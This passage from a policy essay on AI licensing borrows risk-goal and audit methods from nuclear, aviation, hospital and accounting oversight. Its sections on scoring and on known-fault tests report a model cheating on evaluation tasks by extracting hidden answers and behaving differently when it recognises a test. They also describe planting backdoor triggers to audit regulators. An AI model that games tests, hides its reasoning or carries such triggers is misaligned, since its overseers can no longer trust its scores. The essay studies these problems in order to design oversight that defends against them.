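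In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed trial safety goals. For each risk to people it suggested two numbers, a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. It also raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that one large accident would count for more than several small ones with the same total. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000.

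The NRC dropped both ideas in its final policy statement of 1986. The statement sets two qualitative goals. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives define "significant". The average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the cancer risk from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans' risk of accidental death was roughly 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives the first ceiling in this table. NRC staff later added the two limits on the reactor itself.

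| Measure | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|
| Prompt death of a person living within a mile, from a reactor accident | 5 in 10 million |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for a person living within ten miles | 2 in a million |
| Large early release of radioactive material, before neighbours can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |

The figures are consistent with each other. If the containment building fails in one core-damage accident out of ten, a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 means a large-release rate of 1 in 100,000. If a large release has a 1 in 20 chance of killing a given neighbour, that neighbour's risk is 5 in 10 million.

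The NRC took years to make the levels agree. Its 1986 statement proposed a much lower ceiling for large releases, 1 in a million, but didn't define "large". The staff tried several definitions and concluded that any of them would make the ceiling several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, so in 1993 the NRC stopped looking for one. Technical limits like this one can make a policy stricter or looser without anyone voting for the change.

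The goals also cover only deaths. Staff pointed out in 1997 that the goals did not address land contamination, which had been extensive after the Chernobyl accident. The question came up again after Fukushima in 2011, but the commissioners never added a goal for land or property. An AI safety goal defined only by deaths would similarly not cover a cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a month.

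### Why the goals never became licence conditions

In 1990 the commissioners decided that the uncertainties in risk assessment were too large for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. They saw the core-damage figure as a benchmark for judging the NRC's own rules. As the advisory committee had argued they should, officials presume that a plant is safe enough if it complies with the regulations, and they judge the regulations by estimating whether the plants built under them, as a group, meet the goals.

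The policy statement was not a regulation, as Travers (2001) reminded the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, but it influenced the guidelines for ordering improvements at existing plants. The commissioners declined to issue his updated version, and the 1986 text still stands. In an earlier paper, NRC (1997), the staff acknowledged that they had used the goals without stating numerically how confident they were in the results.

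Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors that the NRC approved in March 2026, gives risk assessment a bigger role. Applicants propose their own overall risk measures and the levels they intend to meet, much as Connecticut's IVOs will. Several commenters complained that they could not tell what the NRC would accept, and one called the requirement subjective. Another objected to the phrase "risk performance objective" because "performance" implies something measurable, while a risk figure is calculated. The NRC (2026) replied that an objective can be based on either measurement or calculation, and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". The law firm K&L Gates notes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) that operators will not have to demonstrate continuously that they meet the objectives.

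An AI licensing authority could follow the advisory committee and use a probability goal to test its own licensing criteria. If the combined estimate for all private regulators' clients exceeded the goal, the authority would tighten the criteria for everyone, and no regulator would lose its licence over one disputed calculation. But the goal would then do little to reward a regulator for outperforming its rivals.

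A second difficulty, measuring how well people run a plant, matters even more for private regulators. The advisory committee wanted a separate objective for this because the available methods mostly analysed a plant's design. Nobody had developed one, and the commissioners accepted that the quality of operation was a major uncertainty that analysts could not quantify in the same way. A private regulator mainly influences its clients' day-to-day conduct, such as whether they review alerts and repair safeguards on time, so a risk estimate based on design documents could be identical under a good regulator and a lax one.

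### One in a billion for aircraft

Aviation's best-known safety limit applies separately to each dangerous failure condition, which is a state that faults can put an aircraft in, such as the loss of all pitch control. European standards require the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure is based on a limit of fewer than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute a hundredth of that rate.

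The result depends on the round figure of 100. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just inside its limit, would have three accidents per 10 million hours even though every part complied.

Designers cannot rely on the probability target alone. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told them to assume that any single component might fail during a flight, however improbable the failure, and to make sure the aircraft could still land safely. The current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show compliance with the underlying rule, and manufacturers may propose others.

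An AI authority could adopt the single-failure rule more easily than the one-in-a-billion target. The rule would require that no single safeguard's failure could allow a catastrophe, however unlikely the developer judged that failure to be. Examiners could check this by switching off a model's safeguards one at a time in a test system and trying to get dangerous help from the model.

### How analysts produce an estimate

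The nuclear figures come from probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. In the simplified plant used earlier to illustrate precursors, the branches for the generators, the pump and the operators give a 1 in 20,000 chance that a loss of outside power melts the fuel. At 0.03 such losses a year, this sequence adds 1.5 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. A full assessment adds up a very large number of sequences.

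A fault tree works backwards from one of those branches to the faults that could cause it. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start one time in 20. Both would fail by coincidence one time in 400. Contaminated fuel or a flood might also disable both at once, say three times in 400, which brings the total to the 1 in 100 assumed in the event tree. An analyst who left out the shared causes would underestimate the chance of both generators failing by a factor of four.

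Component failure rates come from maintenance records. If generators across the industry fail in 5% of starts, analysts might treat that figure as 5 failures in 100 starts and then add the plant's own record. A plant with no failures in 20 starts would get an estimated failure rate of 5 ÷ 120, or 4.2%.

No such records exist for human error, so analysts rely on simulator exercises, published tables and judgement. If the operators fail to restore power in time three times in ten instead of one in ten, the whole sequence becomes three times as likely. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing, when assessing the 737 MAX, had assumed pilots would react quickly and correctly if a flight-control function activated by mistake, and had rated that failure well below catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes had by then killed 346 people.

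Multiplying estimates compounds their uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities in the event tree could plausibly be three times higher or lower, their product could be nearly seven times higher or lower, even if the errors were independent. The range is lopsided, so its average is about twice its median, and a goal has to specify which to use. The NRC uses the average. Its 1990 study of severe accident risks estimated core damage from internal faults at the Surry plant in Virginia at 4 in 100,000 a year, with a 90% range from about 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. That average is well below the benchmark, but the top of the range is above it.

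Other specialists then review the assessment, and analysts update it as equipment and knowledge change. The results can change a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, describes two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same owner and the same basic design. The first estimates made Watts Bar about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system in one family of reactors has worked much less reliably than estimated in the risk assessments.

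That last comparison is the most useful kind of check because it tests an input against experience. Reviewers can do the same for pumps, generators and operators in simulators. But reviewers cannot test whether the list of sequences is complete, and the advisory committee warned in 1987 that some incompleteness was inevitable.

### Estimates against the historical record

Only nuclear power has a long enough history to compare such estimates with events, and people still disagree about how the two compare. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have melted fuel on a large scale, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 4,000. Both rates are higher than the American benchmark of one per 10,000.

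Critics conclude that the models are too optimistic. Some also count earlier partial meltdowns, such as the one at the experimental Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, which makes the record look worse. Defenders reply that Chernobyl had a Soviet design with no full containment building, and that operators everywhere made changes after each accident. The accidents and the operating years must be counted for the same set of reactors, so anyone who excludes Chernobyl should also exclude the years that similar reactors have run safely.

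Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and are consistent with anything from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. If every reactor had just met the benchmark, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about one in three. If every reactor had been as safe as Surry was estimated to be, the chance would have been about 5%. The record is therefore consistent with the benchmark but casts some doubt on much lower rates.

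Engineers can fix the cause of any accident, so if such fixes made the old record out of date, as the defenders argue, the relevant number of accidents would always be zero. The Fukushima accident was caused by a tsunami far higher than the plant's defences allowed for, at a site where the operator had postponed protective work in 2008. The accident record is better evidence of how often analysts miss something than of how likely the same accident is to recur.

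### Risk thresholds and risk models for AI

No government has set a probability goal for AI catastrophes, but the nuclear objective can illustrate what one might require. Applied to all 340 million Americans, a risk of 5 in 10 million a year comes to about 170 expected deaths a year. To stay within that limit, an AI catastrophe that killed a million Americans would have to happen less often than about once in 6,000 years. The 1980 committee's rule, also a reasonable reading of US nuclear policy, would count a million deaths as about 16 million and lower the limit to about once in 90,000 years.

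The government would then have to divide the allowance among private regulators, as aviation divides its allowance among failure conditions. Splitting one in 6,000 equally among five regulators would give each one in 30,000. An equal split would be generous to a regulator with one small client and harsh on one that oversaw the largest developer, so shares would have to reflect exposure and danger.

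In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds of this kind from capability thresholds, which define what a model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They prefer risk thresholds in principle but think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. They therefore advise developers to use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. This is close to the NRC's position, in which the probability informs the rule that people apply. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

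*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear method to AI more directly. Assessors examine a wide range of hazards and the ways a system could lead to harm. They assign likelihood and severity to bands and record the evidence and assumptions for each. Bands suit the quality of the evidence, but a licensing authority could place two regulators in the same band even if their risks differed several-fold.

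*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attempts to quantify risk using nine models of cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts linked these quantities to an AI model's scores on two sets of hacking tasks, using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The researchers also asked language models to act as experts, then combined thousands of random draws from the estimates to produce a range.

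An invented example shows how such a model works. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack five times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI adds 20% to the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per success, and raises the success rate to 3%, these changes multiply together and the total rises to $52 million, 2.6 times the original. If the success rate with AI could be anywhere from 2.2% to 5%, the increase would be between $18 million and $66 million, and it would be unclear whether it exceeded a threshold of $40 million.

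Estimates of biological risk rest almost entirely on judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of DNA orders was compulsory. AI would therefore add 1.2 percentage points of risk without these measures and 0.1 with them. Setting a risk threshold requires estimates of this kind, but these are opinions about something none of the experts has seen.

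### When the argument itself is wrong

A range of uncertainty covers doubt about the inputs to a model. It leaves out the chance that the model is wrong in some way its builders have not noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the claimed risk is tiny. If an argument puts the chance of a disaster at p, there is a chance e that the argument is flawed, and the chance of disaster is q if it is, then

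overall risk = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose a private regulator's analysis puts the yearly risk from a client at 1 in a million. The authority thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then 0.99 in a million plus 10 in a million, or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed, so even a claimed risk of zero would leave the total at 10 in a million.

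Careful scientists have made mistakes of this sort. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. Ord and his co-authors distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. Checking the arithmetic would have caught only an error in the calculation.

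The formula changes how an authority should compare private regulators. Suppose regulator A claims a risk of 1 in a million and regulator B claims 10 in a million. If both analyses have a 1% chance of being flawed, the overall risks are 11 and 20 in a million, so A's tenfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. If A rushed its analysis and the chance of a flaw is 5%, A's overall risk rises to 51 in a million, and B, still at 20, is the safer choice.

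Both e and q are guesses too. In nuclear power, the historical record offers at least a rough value for q, but AI has no comparable record. An official could also abuse the formula by choosing a large q to block any product. But leaving the term out amounts to setting e to zero, and few people would defend that value for a model of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

A second analysis reduces the problem if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in only one case in 10,000, and the overall risk would fall to about 1.1 in a million. If half the flaws in the first analysis also appeared in the second, because both teams had trusted the same study, the risk would be about 6 in a million. Knight and Leveson tested versions of one program and found that they often failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to expect something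 closer to the higher figure.

### Comparing private regulators' estimates

Two regulators' estimates can differ because of their clients or their assumptions. In an invented example, regulator A assumes that 50 people a year will seriously try to use a client's model for an attack and that the model's safeguards will stop 98% of them. Regulator B assumes 200 people and safeguards that stop 99%. If each person who gets through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, A reports 0.001 successful attacks a year and B reports 0.002. A looks better only because it assumed fewer attackers. If both had assumed 100, A's figure would be 0.002 and B's would be 0.001.

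The authority could prevent this by publishing a common model that fixes the number of attackers and their chance of success, so that regulators supply only the figures for their clients' safeguards. Examiners could then concentrate on those figures, which they can test. However, an error in the common model would skew every estimate in the same direction, so regulators should be free to submit their own model alongside it and explain the difference.

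Independent re-estimation guards against analysts who shade their estimates to suit a client. The authority would pay a second team to assess the same system without seeing the first result. A large gap between the two estimates, say more than tenfold, would trigger a joint review. The recalculation at Watts Bar suggests that gaps of this size would be fairly common at first, so it would be unfair to punish a regulator for one. Punishment would be easier to justify if a regulator's estimates were lower than the second team's in nine cases out of ten.

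The authority could also score regulators on forecasts of nearer-term events. It might ask each regulator for the probability that outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within 30 days, then let the testers try. It could grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

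Suppose regulator A estimates a 10% chance that testers will defeat each of 20 safeguards, regulator B estimates 40%, and the testers defeat eight within a month. A's Brier score is 0.33 and B's is 0.24, where lower is better. The results are also about 500 times as likely if B's estimate was right as if A's was, which is strong evidence for B's estimate over A's.

The authority would have to set the same questions for everyone, or regulators would choose easy ones. It should also ask about safeguards at other regulators' clients, because a regulator can influence what happens at its own clients. Expertise does not guarantee a good score. In the forecasting survey on biological risk, most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025.

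Scores on nearer events cannot confirm a regulator's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because the regulator might predict test results accurately yet leave out the path that a real attacker would take. The authority can still score every part of the risk model that produces observable results, such as how often safeguards fail, how quickly staff respond to alerts and how many suspicious accounts appear each month. It can then give less weight to the estimates of a regulator that gets those wrong.

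## Audit pass marks and tests with known answers

An authority that arranges tests to check regulators' forecasts can also set targets for the test results. Audit pass marks usually apply to clients' systems, while a known-answer test checks whether the regulator notices faults that the authority already knows about. Both can produce hundreds of observations within weeks, whereas catastrophes are too rare to provide a useful count.

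### The Chinese pass marks

The refusal limits that Hadfield and Clark reported now appear in a Chinese national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 kinds of risky content, from incitement to overthrow the state to age discrimination. The assessor, which may be the company that provides the service, builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

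| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Only the 90% pass mark is in the main text. The pass marks for refusals are in an appendix "for reference", while the main text tells providers to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. The third question bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

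A model can meet an overall pass mark while failing one subject completely. The first bank needs only 50 of its 2,000 questions to be on terrorism and extremism. A model that gave harmful answers to all 50 and answered everything else well would score about 97.5%. A licensing authority should therefore set a separate pass mark for each of the most dangerous subjects.

A model can also pass a 300-question test by luck. If a model refused 93% of a large bank of questions that it should refuse, it would still reach 95% on a random sample of 300 about one time in ten. If the provider could draw a new sample after each failure, the model would have about a two in three chance of passing within ten attempts. A licence should limit the number of attempts or combine the results of all of them.

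A pass also gives little information about how much harm a service does. If one in every 1,000 questions from real users is dangerous, a model exactly at both refusal limits would answer 50 dangerous questions in every million and refuse about 50,000 harmless ones. A service with the same scores whose users asked ten times as many dangerous questions would answer 500 of them.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

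An authority also has to decide how to score a model that cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

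| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

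If a licence required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and covered under the other two. METR's rule makes sense if the authority wants to know how much honest work a model can do. It is too lenient for a danger threshold, because a model that finds a way round a test's restrictions has shown an ability that should worry a regulator.

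Dropping the tasks on which a model cheated can also bias its score. In an invented example, a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. Its score is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% if the authority drops those 20 tasks. The last figure assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, but it may have cheated because they were hard. When METR dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, it had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks.

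METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. A licence should therefore fix the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before the test. It should also protect the tester's right to publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

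### Testing a regulator with known faults

When clients' systems meet a pass mark, that is only indirect evidence about the regulator, since a careful developer might pass under any regulator. An authority can test the regulator's own ability in three ways.

- **Planted faults.** With a client's help, examiners switch off a filter in a copy of its product, add records of an agent exceeding its permissions to a log, or train a copy of a model to give dangerous help when a request contains a certain phrase. They then see what the regulator reports. Some of the test systems should have no planted faults, or a regulator could get full marks by reporting a problem everywhere. Few of the client's staff should know about the test, because a client with a lenient regulator has a reason to warn it.
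- **Blind re-audit.** A second team audits a random sample of the regulator's clients without seeing its findings. This checks for real faults rather than invented ones, but it can't reveal faults that both teams miss.
- **Repeated red-teaming.** Outside testers run the same attacks on every model the regulator has approved. They try each attack many times because a model's answers vary. An attack that works once in 100 tries has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

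In each case the authority can calculate

miss rate = known serious faults the regulator did not report ÷ all known serious faults

The detection rate is the remaining share. To compare two regulators with detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of faults each one has to face is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm when the regulators are equally good and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Telling 90% detection from 70% takes about 62 faults per regulator. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 690, so this method is good at finding weak regulators and poor at ranking strong ones.

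Enforcing a fixed minimum detection rate takes fewer planted faults. An authority could plant 25 faults and fail any regulator that missed six or more. That rule would have about a 3% chance of wrongly failing a regulator that detects 90% of faults, and about an 81% chance of failing one that detects 70%.

These figures assume that each fault tests the regulator independently. If examiners planted 62 copies of the same disabled filter, a regulator that missed one would probably miss them all.

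### Blind re-surveys of American hospitals

Medicare has used blind re-audits to check private inspectors for decades. About 82% of the hospitals in the programme qualify through a private accrediting organisation, which inspects them in place of state inspectors. State inspectors then surveyed a sample of these hospitals again within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor had found. The table uses figures from the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and the last column is calculated from them.

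| Facilities and fiscal year | Re-surveys | State found serious faults | Accreditor missed a serious fault | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of facilities with serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Hospitals, 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |
| Outpatient surgery centres, 2019 | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

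The disparity rate is the number of facilities where the accreditor missed a serious fault, divided by all re-surveys. By that measure, accreditors of home health agencies seem about five times as good as accreditors of hospitals. But in 2019 both groups missed serious faults at the same share of the facilities that had them. Their disparity rates differed because state inspectors found serious faults at far fewer home health agencies. CMS explains that these agencies treat patients at home, so inspectors have no building to check for faults. An AI authority that copied the disparity rate would favour regulators with low-risk clients. The share in the last column largely avoids this problem, although for home health agencies it is based on only eight cases.

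The accreditors may have done better than 88% suggests. CMS assumes that any serious fault the state found was already there when the accreditor visited, up to 60 days earlier, but some may have appeared since. State inspectors can also make mistakes. CMS says that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor's work is unsatisfactory.

Small samples make accreditors harder to compare. In 2020 the accreditor DNV missed serious faults at 6 of 9 re-surveyed hospitals, and the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, missed them at 10 of 26. DNV's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. CMS does not calculate a rate from fewer than five re-surveys.

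CMS suspended the re-surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Its contractors now watch an accreditor's team at work, with one observer for each surveyor, instead of doing their own survey, according to The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*. Under a rule announced in June 2026, accreditors with unacceptable scores must submit a public correction plan (CMS, 2026).

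Observers can notice things that a re-survey would miss. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), a state surveyor in a pilot saw an accreditor's team give hospital staff detailed advice about the survey before it began. But the accreditor's staff know that someone is watching them, and there is no second list of faults to compare with theirs, so CMS will learn more about how accreditors work and less about what they miss.

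### Inspections of audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the four largest firms, that share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% over the same period.

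CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of the latest fall happening by luck at 1 in 14,000. It considers whether the firms improved or the PCAOB became more lenient after the government replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The article says any answer is speculative because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

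The PCAOB did not become lenient with everyone. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. The PCAOB may still have been lenient with the four largest firms, which have the most political influence.

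An AI licensing authority could avoid this uncertainty by testing its examiners each year, mixing some old audit files with agreed verdicts into their normal work. If examiners missed more of the known faults than the year before, their standards would have slipped. If they found as many as before while regulators' results improved, the improvement would probably be real.

Pass rates also depend on how inspectors choose cases. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 mainly for their risk, 12 at random and four to study particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Finding no deficiencies in 12 random audits is consistent with a true deficiency rate as high as 22%, so the random sample was too small to show much. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not representative and that results are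 not necessarily comparable between firms or years. Choosing risky cases helps find faults, but a licence target needs a separate random sample large enough to measure the deficiency rate.

An audit can also be deficient without causing harm. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. Most deficiencies may therefore do little damage, but PCAOB inspectors see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong.

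### Covert tests at airports

Covert tests of American airport security have had worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy attempts were enough to show that detection was poor, since the true detection rate was probably no higher than 12%. ABC reported a failure rate of around 80% in further tests in 2017.

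Yet no attacker brought down an airliner with something carried through an American checkpoint in those years. Perhaps few people tried, or perhaps the screening deterred people who did not know how often it failed. The tests measured how often screeners found a hidden weapon, which was not enough to calculate how many attacks the screening had prevented.

Airports also test screeners during ordinary work by adding artificial images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An AI authority could similarly add invented dangerous conversations to the queue that a regulator's staff review. It should keep them rare, because people are better at finding things they see often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. A regulator whose staff saw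 invented conversations every day might score well on the test and still miss a real one.

### What the tests leave out

Examiners can only plant the kinds of fault they know about. Suppose a regulator finds 95% of familiar faults but only 10% of unfamiliar ones, and a third of its clients' real faults are unfamiliar. It would score 95% on the test but find only about 67% of the real faults. The authority can reduce this problem by waiting for researchers to publish a new attack, then trying it on every model that regulators approved earlier. No regulator could have prepared for that exact attack, though differences between the regulators' clients would also affect the results.

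Finding a fault also does no good unless somebody repairs it. A regulator that finds 90% of faults but gets clients to fix only half of those removes 45% of all faults, while one that finds 70% and gets 90% of those fixed removes 63%. The authority should therefore repeat each test after the repair deadline and count the faults that remain.

A third problem, specific to AI, is that a model may recognise a test while taking it and behave differently. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 80% otherwise, and recognises nine tests in ten. It would score about 96%, enough to meet the Chinese pass mark for refusals, while answering one in five dangerous requests from real users.

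Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on anonymised requests from real users. They can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it suspects a test. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models on the content of that reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A licence that relies on test scores should therefore require clients to give examiners the chain of thought and forbid clients to train models to make it look harmless.

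## How regulators and the regulated game targets

Gaming a target means improving the measured figure without improving what officials want to measure. People who know which figure an official will judge them by often change how they work, and some falsify the figure. People and AI models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart concluded from the British government's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her claim is stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency.

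In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Under Goodhart's law, the number no longer predicts what it used to predict. Under Campbell's law, the work itself can also get worse. If a school drills its pupils for one exam, their marks become a worse measure of what they know, and they also learn less of everything else.

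*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that staff at some ambulance services altered response-time records under a British target, an example of Goodhart's law. In Scotland, 6% of cardiac arrest patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that reaching them in five to eight minutes would raise the share to between 8% and 10%. England's health regulator said that meeting an eight-minute target could save up to 1,800 lives a year. That forecast assumed that recorded response times would remain accurate, but the alterations broke the link between recorded times and survival.

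### Gaming with true figures and with false ones

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes three kinds of gaming that were common in Soviet industry and reappeared in English health care. Each probably has a counterpart in AI oversight.

A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result. Soviet factory directors learned to exceed the plan only slightly. If a licensing authority set each private regulator's ceiling at 90% of its harm rate the year before, a regulator that cut its rate from 18 harms per million uses to 10 would face a ceiling of 9, while one that cut it to 17 would face 15.3. A regulator that knew how to reach 10 would therefore have reason to spread the improvement over several years, and people would suffer avoidable harm in the meantime.

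A threshold effect draws everyone towards the target, including those who were doing better. If a licence requires each client's model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, a client whose model refuses 99.5% could save money by loosening its filter until the model refused only 95.5%. It would still pass, but its model would answer nine times as many dangerous requests. Bevan and Hood point out that reducing either the threshold effect or the ratchet effect tends to worsen the other. A single target for everyone removes the ratchet effect but strengthens the threshold effect, and basing targets on past results does the reverse.

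Output distortion means neglecting whatever the target leaves out. One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A private regulator whose target caps harmful chatbot answers could move its reviewers from AI agents' logs to chatbot conversations. Turning away risky clients to meet a target is another form of output distortion.

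In all three cases the figures can be accurate. Falsifying data is a separate problem, because it changes the record and may leave the work unchanged. A private regulator would be falsifying data if it lowered an incident's severity grade so that the incident no longer counted. An auditor who checked every record could catch this, but would find nothing wrong with the eye hospital's figures.

Vague definitions make it hard to tell gaming from honest judgment. English ambulance services each decided which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose or changed a call's category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but inspectors found firm evidence of this only once. A private AI regulator deciding whether an incident was "serious" would have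 similar freedom.

### Ambulances in four countries

All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same ambulance target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but only England attached serious consequences to it. From 2002 the English government published a rating of zero to three stars for every ambulance service, based mainly on a few key targets. Managers had reason to take the ratings seriously, since six of the 12 hospitals that received no stars in 2001 had lost their chief executives.

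Bevan and Hamblin's figures show how closely performance followed the ratings. This table covers 32 English services in its first year and 31 in its last.

| Standard | Place in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
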